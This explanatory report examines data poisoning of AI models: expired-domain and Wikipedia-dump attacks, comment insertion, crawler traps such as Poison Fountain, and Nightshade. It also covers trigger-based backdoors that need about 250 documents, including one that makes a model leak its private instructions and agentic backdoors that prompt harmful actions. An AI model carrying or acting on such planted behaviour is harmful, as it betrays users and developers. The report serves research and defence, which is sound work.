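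Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) also used Open Pangram, on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, and found a much lower figure. About one in ten of the pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing, according to Pew's *Weekly Roundup*. Pew's figure for pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was 35%, according to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026).

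Studies of new text generally find higher shares of AI-generated text than studies of all pages. Dolezal and colleagues, whose work Visokay and colleagues summarise, looked at new English pages in the Internet Archive. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite counted only articles and found that the AI-generated share had been level at about half since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite counts an article as primarily AI-generated if detectors attribute most of its text to AI writing or assistance.

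| Study | Text | Machine-written share | Correction for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawled pages, August 2026 | 24% | Both kinds |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only crawled pages, August 2026 | 33% | Both kinds |
| Pew Research Center | English crawled pages, July 2026 | 10% | None |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | 35% | None |
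| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% | None |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | False positives only |

The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is hard to explain because both studies used the same detector and archive. Pew found signs of AI in only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it presumably set the detector more strictly and missed more machine-written text. But for missed text alone to explain the gap, Pew's setting would have to catch less than 30% of machine-written pages. The two studies may also have differed in which pages they counted and how much editing they required.

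These figures don't measure how much text would harm a model, since some machine-written pages are accurate and useful and some human-written ones are junk. The share of machine-written text in a training corpus depends on which sites the corpus draws from. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or edited text on about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites, against 29.5% on .com sites. The figure was 11.6% on the few hundred sites with the most important links pointing to them, and 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which include many small businesses and personal pages.

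### When bad data helps

Some supposedly bad text is useful. Shuffled pages improved larger models in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a benefit from toxic text. In the second study, researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to the pretraining data of a relatively small model. They then tried to make the finished model less toxic by prompting it or by "steering" it, which means adjusting its internal signals while it writes. The table gives scores on two measures of toxicity, where lower is better.

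| Training data and treatment | First toxicity score | Second toxicity score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no treatment | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic data, no treatment | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, prompting | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |

Without treatment, the toxic data made the model more toxic. But both treatments worked better on this model than on the one trained on clean data. A model trained on a lot of abusive text probably represents abuse more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress. When toxic data exceeded 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model.

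Training on the toxic data gave the developer more control over the model. It also raised the loss slightly, and steering raised it a little more, so the experiment gives no reason to expect abusive text to improve accuracy. The experiment does suggest that quality classifiers, which score documents before training, can remove text that would have benefited the model.

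## How web text reaches a training corpus, and how much poison an attack needs

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose what share of the training set would be poison and added the junk themselves. An attacker who publishes on the web must first get the text into a corpus, so how much they need to publish depends on both the share they want and the probability that their text is included.

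### From web page to corpus

Suppose a food blog publishes a recipe and readers comment on it. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links, may or may not find the page. Some sites block crawlers or use a robots.txt file to list pages that crawlers should not visit.

If the crawler fetches the page, it saves the HTML, the code a browser uses to build the page. The HTML contains the recipe and usually the comments, along with menus, cookie notices and advertising slots. An extraction program removes most of these extras and keeps the plain text. Other programs then filter the documents and remove duplicates. Finally, the developer combines the remaining web text with other sources, such as encyclopedias and computer code, and decides how much of each to use in training.

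An outsider can directly influence only what the crawler finds, by publishing on their own site, posting on someone else's, or buying an expired domain. Site owners decide who may post, the crawler's operator decides what to fetch, and the model's developer decides what to keep. But an outsider may know a lot about those decisions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that developers of open models often publish their data sources and processing tools.

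Timing limits an attacker too. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so somebody who takes over a site in October can't change what the crawler collected there in August. Suppose a corpus draws equally on 50 monthly crawls and the attacker can reach only the latest one. To supply 1% of the corpus, they would have to supply half the text from that crawl.

### More text than anyone can read

Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. A person reading one page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 18,000 years to read the whole crawl.

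Developers can read a random sample instead, which works much better against high-volume poisoning than against a small attack. If 1% of a corpus is junk, a sample of 1,000 documents should contain about ten junk documents. If an attacker has added 250 documents to a corpus of 2 billion, the chance that the sample contains any of them is about 1 in 8,000. Sampling only helps if the reader can recognise junk.

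### Buying expired domains

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could edit the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get material into one. They began with image-text datasets, which developers use to train models that match pictures with descriptions.

The maintainers of these datasets often can't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so they publish a list of image addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years later. Some of the domain names have expired by then, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses while the captions in the list stay the same.

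The table gives the figures for six of the datasets. The last column is a lower bound, which the researchers calculated by assuming that the domains with the most images per dollar are bought first.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
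| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired by then.

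An attacker who only wants a model to mislabel particular pictures would have more than enough images. In a simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M for each picture they targeted, which is 0.00025% of the dataset. The resulting model gave the targeted picture the wrong label they had chosen in 60% of cases.

An attacker who wanted to lower the model's general performance would run out of expired domains to buy. Together, those domains held 0.71% of LAION-400M, so no budget could have bought a 1% share this way. The price per image also rises once the domains with the lowest price per image are gone. Spending $1,000 instead of $60, about 17 times as much, buys only about five times as many images.

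To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their own server returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. They also checked two datasets for domains that had changed hands and then served different images, and found no sign that anyone had tried the attack. One dataset had a single such domain, which belonged to a reseller and returned an advertisement, and the other had none.

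Maintainers of six of the datasets have since added a cryptographic hash for each image, a code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check these hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Checking images against hashes of the originals can remove a lot of usable data, because an image that a website has only resized fails the check just as a poisoned one does. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who insisted on exact matches would throw away 62% of the images still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

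### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The same trick does not work on Common Crawl's text, because its users download stored pages rather than a list of addresses. A stored copy is most vulnerable when it is being made. Carlini and colleagues studied this on Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its official copies, called dumps, instead of crawling the live site.

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. A dump, however, keeps whatever was on a page when the copying program reached it. The English dump started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and copied articles in a predictable order. Researchers could usually estimate to within about 30 minutes when the program would reach an article, based on past dumps.

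They then used 18 months of edit history to measure how long bad edits last. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From the two measurements, they estimated that an attacker could get a bad edit into the dump for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves. They doubt that anyone would reach 6.5% in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals.

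The share of a training corpus that an attacker could poison this way depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for a later OLMo model. Poisoning 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of the documents in the corpus. The two estimates use different units (data and documents), but 0.27% is probably far too high for a corpus made up mostly of general web pages.

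Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of them from a bad edit that happened to land just before the copy. Or it could hold each dump for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made during that time. They estimated that editors catch about 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. The team told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and researchers there acknowledged it.

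Neither remedy works for the wider web. An ordinary website has no community of editors to undo a bad change, and Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare a page with, since web pages change all the time for good reasons.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues looked for a way into that wider web and settled on comment sections. Their method, called HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability by multiplying the chances of passing three stages:

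P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers took 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments, in saved copies of the pages, with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the edited copies through the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The inserted text survived on 71.9% of the edited pages.

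Those pages then went through the Dolma 3 filters. General rules let 28.8% of them through, a language check let through 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier 47.1% of the rest, which leaves 5.5%. The full estimate is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, a small discrepancy that makes no difference to the argument.) Pages with their original comments survived filtering slightly more often, at 7.2%, so most of the loss had nothing to do with the inserted text. Repeatedly rewriting the text in response to the filters' verdicts did not raise its survival significantly either.

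The researchers tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with its default settings. Real sites may have moderators and spam filters that don't show up in a saved page, so 0.13% is more of an upper bound than a forecast. Many sites also require an account. In a larger count in the same paper, only about 23% of the pages with comment software accepted comments without one. If the same proportion holds for the 3.4%, an attacker without accounts has an inclusion probability of about 0.03%.

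The estimate could be wrong in the other direction for some developers, because it comes from one set of filters and one public crawler. Companies that run their own crawlers may fetch different pages and keep more or fewer of them.

Advertisements did not work as a way to place text on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a page's scripts run, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots filled, but about three-quarters of them held a frame from another site, whose contents the extraction program can't read. The only readable text they found was leftover code or automatic link suggestions from Google.

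Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test on about 250 to 300 documents for each kind of poison, random characters survived rewriting in 1.2% of the documents, while claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore defends well against gibberish but poorly against fluent text, whether false or merely useless.

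### Backdoors need a fixed number of documents

The protection from an inclusion probability of 0.13% depends on how many documents the attacker needs, and for a backdoor that number is small.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (not the team that studied training divergence) ran the first full test of backdoors planted in pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, and then put the models through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The one that failed was meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests. One of the surviving attacks, a backdoor that made the model answer in gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million, were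 poisoned.

Without the trigger, the models poisoned with the gibberish backdoor wrote as coherently as clean ones. The poison did not lower general performance.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that an attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is. The earlier experiments described the attack as a percentage, which suggested that bigger training sets would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing the trigger followed by random tokens, and trained every configuration three times.

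The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The model's output stayed normal without the trigger, but its perplexity rose by more than 200 when the trigger appeared. The researchers considered a rise of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse.

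Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model sensible predictions after the trigger. The attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the longer gaps between poisoned documents.

The largest training set Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, and nobody knows for certain that 250 documents would be enough in one 15 times larger. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

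Later research still mostly studies planted behaviours. For example, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned web text can make an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, take a harmful action once all its later training is complete.

Comments can also shift a model's output without any trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on text in which 0.1% of the tokens were praise for one company over a rival. The rate at which their 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points. The effect is still targeted, since it is confined to questions about those companies.

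### Lower general performance needs a share

The damage from an untargeted attack depends on the fraction of the corpus that is poisoned, because the attack can't rely on a trigger and the clean text counteracts the poison.

The 250 documents give an attacker complete control over the model's response to one phrase but have no measurable effect on everything else. They make up 0.00016% of the training data, so under the earlier limit of −ln(1 − α) on the added loss, they could raise a loss of 2 or 3 on clean text by at most 0.0000016.

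*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies the loss on clean text, so it measures poison as a share of tokens. Its experiments keep all the clean documents and add gibberish or French translations of English text.

Suppose a finished corpus contains 3.8 trillion tokens, a realistic size for a large open web corpus, and the attacker wants 1% of it. They need 38 billion tokens. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, the average in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, that comes to

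38 billion / 1,680 ≈ 22.6 million documents

in the finished corpus. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker has to make

22.6 million / 0.0013 ≈ 17.4 billion attempts.

The table compares this with other aims.

| Aim | Poison tokens in the corpus | Documents in the corpus | Attempts at 0.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with 250 documents | 420,000 | 250 | 190,000 |
| 0.1% share | 3.8 billion | 2.3 million | 1.7 billion |
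| 1% share | 38 billion | 22.6 million | 17.4 billion |
| 5% share | 190 billion | 113 million | 87 billion |

An "attempt" here means trying one page from the crawl, and 96.6% of pages have no comments. Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 attempts for the backdoor would therefore reach a page where the attacker could post. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily do this, even if they have somewhat overestimated the inclusion probability.

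A 1% share is about 90,000 times as demanding and would take eight times as many pages as the whole August 2026 crawl contains. Even this estimate favors the attacker, because it assumes unrealistically long comments of 1,680 tokens. The comments in the simulation averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. At that length, a 1% share needs 760 million surviving comments and 585 billion attempts.

An attacker who posted one comment in every comment section in every crawl would still supply far less than 1% of the corpus. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, up to 3.4% × 71.9%, or 2.4%, of the documents in the finished corpus could carry an inserted comment. Documents average 1,680 tokens, so one 50-token comment in each of these would make up about 0.07% of the corpus. Reaching 1% would take a dozen or more comments on each page.

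(The same calculation affects a comparison in the HALFLIFE paper. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. But the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of documents left after filtering. Measured in the same way, comments could reach many more documents than the comparison suggests, though only a small part of each.)

An attacker with their own websites can fill whole pages and doesn't depend on comment sections. Zhang, Rando and colleagues note that anyone can put a billion tokens of arbitrary text on a website, and 38 such sites would hold enough for the 1% share if every page reached the corpus. A language model or a simple program can easily produce that much text, but getting it into the corpus is harder. If the pages survived filtering at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured, the crawler would have to collect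 411 million of them, or about a fifth of the pages in the August crawl. That crawl collected an average of 53 pages per host. Large sites get far more, but a new site with no links from elsewhere is unlikely to.

### What a 1% share would achieve

An attacker who managed all this might still have little effect on the model's accuracy. In the experiments with random tokens described earlier, a 1% share made no consistent difference to accuracy. If the junk only displaces useful text, the developer can make up for it with about 1% more computation. That could still be expensive on a large training run, but the attacker would probably have spent a lot too.

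Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, provide a test at a similar scale, though their purpose was to save money by running ten experiments on one language model at once, including two of the backdoors from Zhang, Rando and colleagues. The experiments altered 3.7 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, or 1.8%. The backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions worked. Yet on 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the alterations.

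With 10,000 questions, chance alone can produce a difference of that size. The test is also milder than it looks, because about 1.5 billion of the altered tokens appear to have been ordinary replacement text, and others were mathematics problems that the model could learn from. The share of unhelpful text was therefore probably 1% or less. Within those limits, the experiment shows that a developer can learn little about a model's general performance from a planted behaviour, since one training run produced both a working backdoor and a practically unchanged score.

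A 1% share could still do harm. Some deep models diverged at 5% scattered noise, which shows that average results can hide unstable runs, and nobody has published a test of 1% hard-to-recognise junk in a corpus of several trillion tokens. But an attacker could plant a working backdoor with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to lower the model's overall accuracy.

### Small languages and specialist subjects

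General harm depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, so small corpora are the easiest to flood. If a language has only a billion tokens of usable web text, a 1% share is 10 million tokens, or about 6,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which a single website could hold. The same share of the 3.8-trillion-token corpus is 22.6 million documents.

Graf and colleagues raise the same concern about languages with little text online. The larger share may also be easier to reach in these languages, because a developer who is short of text is likely to filter less strictly and fewer people can read the language well enough to notice a problem.

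Wikipedia is also a bigger risk for these languages. Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for 35 other editions and found 22 easier to poison than English Wikipedia. The share of articles an attacker could affect ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so an attacker can predict more accurately when each article will be copied. As with English, editing limits would probably keep an attacker from reaching these figures.

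Developers also depend more on Wikipedia when a language has little other text. If Wikipedia supplies 40% of a corpus, an attacker who could alter 8.2% of that Wikipedia text would control up to 3.3% of the training data. The equivalent figure for the English-language Dolma 3 was 0.004%. Google trained Multilingual BERT, an older model, only on Wikipedia in 104 languages, so an attacker's share of the corpus in each language would have equaled their share of that language's articles.

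A specialist corpus, such as one about veterinary medicine, is small because few sites cover the subject. An attacker can guess which sites a developer will use, but the developer can check a short list of sites by hand, which is impossible with 40 million hosts. The danger is greater if the developer collects every page that mentions the subject, because an attacker can then add pages. Developers also often train on specialist text in a separate stage at the end, where no general text dilutes the poison.

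Flooding a small language's training data can go unnoticed when that data is part of a much larger corpus. Ten million tokens are 0.0003% of a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, far too little to affect a model's overall score. But they could be 1% of the training data in that language, and only a test in that language would reveal any harm.

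## Sites that feed useless text to AI crawlers

Some website owners already serve huge quantities of junk text to AI companies' crawlers. A crawler that enters one of these sites can keep collecting pages as long as its operator allows, so an attacker can reach the necessary volume more easily with such a site than by posting comments. It is much less clear whether developers train on what their crawlers collect there.

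### How a crawler trap works

A crawler keeps a queue of web addresses. It downloads the first page, adds any new links to the end of the queue, and repeats. On an ordinary site, it eventually runs out of new links. A crawler trap, or tarpit, is a program that generates a page for whatever address the crawler requests. Each page links to several more addresses inside the trap, so the queue grows faster than the crawler can empty it.

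Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured this by crawling an ordinary site and a trap site on their own computers. They finished crawling the ordinary site after 395 requests. The trap gave them an average of 4.37 new addresses per request, and 5,053 addresses were still unvisited when they stopped after 1,500 requests.

Company crawlers fetch many more pages. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website that Silvers built for a company that doesn't exist. The site has a practically unlimited number of pages and doesn't restrict bots. In five months it received a billion requests for 969 million different addresses, nearly half as many pages as Common Crawl collected from the whole web in August 2026. Bots that Silvers attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba made 248 million of the requests, OpenAI's GPTBot made 151 million and Anthropic's ClaudeBot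 made 63 million.

At its busiest, the site served about 1,500 pages a second, each around 125 kilobytes before compression. A billion pages of that size would total 125 terabytes, which the crawlers' operators would have to process and then store or discard. But the site has to generate and send all those pages, and Alibaba's bots once overwhelmed Silvers' server.

One percent of the large corpus considered earlier would be 22.6 million documents, and GPTBot alone made more than six times that many requests. But Silvers' program assembled its pages from lists of ready-made content, so they repeat a lot of material, and a developer can easily limit how many pages to keep from one site. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept any of the pages for training.

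### Nepenthes, Iocaine and AI Labyrinth

A pseudonymous programmer released Nepenthes in January 2025. Site owners can use it to protect their own content or to waste AI companies' resources, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. It deliberately generates pages slowly, which also reduces the load on the site's own processor, according to Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025).

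Nepenthes writes its text with a Markov chain. It records which words follow each short run of words in a sample text, then writes new text by repeatedly choosing one of the recorded next words at random. Short phrases usually sound natural, but the passage as a whole means nothing.

Gergely Nagy's Iocaine, which he discusses in an interview with Open Source Security (2026), appeared in the same month. It works with a reverse proxy, a program that receives all requests to a site and routes them. The proxy sends suspected bots to Iocaine and everyone else to the real site. According to the documentation for version 1.0.0, Iocaine only generates garbage and doesn't try to slow crawlers down. Its pages consist of titles, strings of words and links, with no article text.

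Nagy now presents Iocaine mainly as a way to reduce the load on a site. According to the current Iocaine documentation, generating a page takes about as few resources as sending a stored file. The links in the maze also help identify bots, because a visitor that appears to use an ordinary browser but requests an address found only in the maze is probably a bot. The documentation also includes a call for site owners to make AI poisoning the norm.

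Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced AI Labyrinth in March 2025. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that blocking a bot alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. AI Labyrinth instead adds hidden links that lead suspected scrapers to pages written in advance by a language model. It is free, but customers have to switch it on. Like Iocaine, it helps identify bots, because a human visitor is very unlikely to follow four hidden links in a row.

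Cloudflare bases AI Labyrinth's decoy pages on real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because it doesn't want to spread misinformation. The language model that writes the pages may still make mistakes, but the text is much less harmful as training data than deliberate nonsense. A page about biology is useless to a crawler collecting a newspaper's articles, but a general-purpose language model could still learn from it. AI Labyrinth is therefore the least likely of the three to lower a model's accuracy.

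| Trap | Main purpose | Text served |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | Waste crawlers' time and computing power | Meaningless text with natural-sounding word sequences |
| Iocaine | Keep bots away from the real site and reduce its load | Titles, strings of words and links |
| AI Labyrinth | Waste crawlers' resources and identify bots | Factual AI-written pages on unrelated subjects |

### Poison Fountain

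Poison Fountain launched in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its founders' statement that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to the human species. The only evidence that its members work for major US AI companies is an anonymous source's statement to The Register, the technology news site that first reported the story.

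A participating website forwards requests from suspected crawlers to the project's server, which generates a new response each time. The responses are mostly computer code and prose that resembles technical documentation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of them in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the prose samples.

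One code sample should have saved a list if it existed and recorded an empty value otherwise. It did the reverse, though its syntax was valid. More than half of the code samples also misused an API, a set of commands through which one program uses another. A prose sample described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist.

A model can't easily separate such text from good code and prose, so it may do more harm than gibberish. But about a third of the samples had no defect, and the errors vary between responses. Random labelling errors largely cancelled out in the image experiments described earlier. Varied coding errors may also cancel out, although nobody has tested this with Poison Fountain's output.

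The project's Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain, depends heavily on the project's developer, who wrote 54% of the posts with a known author between February and June 2026 and announced 11 new versions of the generator in that period. Other programmers have built tools around Poison Fountain. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, puts hidden links to poisoned pages on every page of a forum. Another crawler trap, miasma, uses Poison Fountain's output by default. These tools make the project easier to adopt, but they aren't evidence of how many sites use it.

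24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, a Croatian news report, connects Poison Fountain with the finding that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor in a model. The comparison is misleading if the aim is to make a model worse in general, because Poison Fountain's mistakes have no trigger and are diluted by all the correct code and prose in the corpus.

### How much of this text reaches a corpus

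Reddit users disagree about whether filters catch such text. Among 43 discussions with testable claims about these tools, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 11 in which users asserted that the text gets past filters and 16 in which users expected filters to remove it.

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so the researchers searched Common Crawl for eight public traps and poison feeds that Reddit users had disclosed. The archive's crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 different junk documents from three of them: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a trap that a blogger had built, and 14 from Poison Fountain's own server. Two other sites, run by Iocaine's developer, added 4,353 documents.

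If each of the six crawls was as large as the one in August, these 4,917 documents made up about one page in 2.6 million. The true number of documents is probably higher, because the search couldn't find undisclosed traps, and when a website passes on Poison Fountain's text, an archive records it under that website's address. The text also changes with every request, so researchers can't find it by searching for copies.

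The researchers then ran samples through reconstructions of the filters behind three public text corpora: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. The table gives the percentage of documents that survived. (The unfiltered pages are in many languages, which partly explains why so few of them survived.)

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
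| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The filters rejected most text from the two traps, but they responded mainly to the format of a page. Pages from the blogger's trap were as meaningless as those from Nepenthes, yet 69% passed the FineWeb filters and 64% passed the C4 filters, a difference the researchers traced to page format. The blogger's trap also reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, so removing duplicates eliminated most of them.

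Poison Fountain's code did best, passing the filters for StarCoder2, a corpus of computer code, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered code from the code-sharing site GitHub. But StarCoder2 draws on shared code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one. At least one tool automates the upload. Asking a language model to find the errors may not help much, since the six models tested agreed poorly or only moderately with human reviewers.

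At least one page from the Nepenthes trap has reached FineWeb, a published training corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of those pages. It included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". In a separate test, FineWeb's filters kept 3% of archived Nepenthes pages, which is consistent with about one of the 36 getting through.

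### False answers from live search

A chatbot can give a false answer even if no one has poisoned its training data. Many chatbots and search engines look up web pages when a user asks a question and add passages from them to the model's input. If a passage is false, the model may repeat it. The model's parameters stay the same, and the false answer can disappear once the search stops returning that page.

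This probably explains the best-known success of the online poisoning communities. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, r/poison, that had gained 46,000 followers since January. (A Reddit spokesperson in the article calls it r/poisonai.) Posts in a coordinated campaign falsely claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a time. The summary was later corrected, which would not have required retraining the model. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire.

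Timing can help show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through search. A journalist quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, far too soon for their developers to have retrained the models on it, so they probably found it through search. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) reports that Google's AI search summaries described a cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese, which also more likely came from search than from training.

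Researchers at DFRLab, which studies online disinformation, found material from Russian and Chinese-aligned propaganda networks in Common Crawl. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), they could sometimes prompt a major open-weights model (one whose parameters are public) to reproduce this material almost word for word. This suggests that the model learned the text in training, but it doesn't show that the model became less accurate on other subjects.

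### Nightshade and image generators

Artists can try to poison image generators by altering their pictures before publishing them. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) developed a tool for this in *Nightshade*. It exploits the fact that even a huge collection of images contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, they found that more than 92% of concepts appeared in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images.

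The researchers first tried mislabelling pictures, such as by giving pictures of cats captions about dogs. This took 500 to 1,000 images per concept, and a developer could easily spot the mismatch. Nightshade instead makes small, computed changes to a picture of a dog so that a person still sees a dog but the model extracts features resembling those of a cat. The altered pictures all push the model in the same direction during training, whereas ordinary pictures of dogs vary a lot and partly counteract one another.

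Fewer than 100 altered images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, produced for one concept. With 50 of them, a request for a car had a high chance of producing a cow. The damage also spread to related concepts. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons.

Each such attack is targeted, but many together can damage a model's output in general. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts at once, SDXL could no longer produce meaningful images for any prompt, probably because a model uses the same basic features, such as shapes and textures, to draw many different things. At 100 images per concept, an attack of that size would take 25,000 images.

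Whether 25,000 images would have this effect on a commercial model depends on how much clean data accompanies them. About 0.05% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, or roughly 294,000, mention dragons. If a developer updated a finished model on 100,000 new images and the same share of captions mentioned dragons, only about 49 would do so, and 100 altered images would outnumber them. Shan and colleagues considered both training from scratch and such updates. Training even the first version of Stable Diffusion from scratch cost about $600,000, so their tests on SDXL presumably involved updates, which make the attack easier.

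Shan and colleagues reported that Nightshade withstood a range of existing defences. Later studies of protected images have been less encouraging for artists. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite research in which such protections weakened after developers adapted their training or simply enlarged the images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examines images altered with Nightshade and with Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style. It uses a program called LightShed, which estimates the changes to an image and subtracts them:

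cleaned image = altered image − estimated changes

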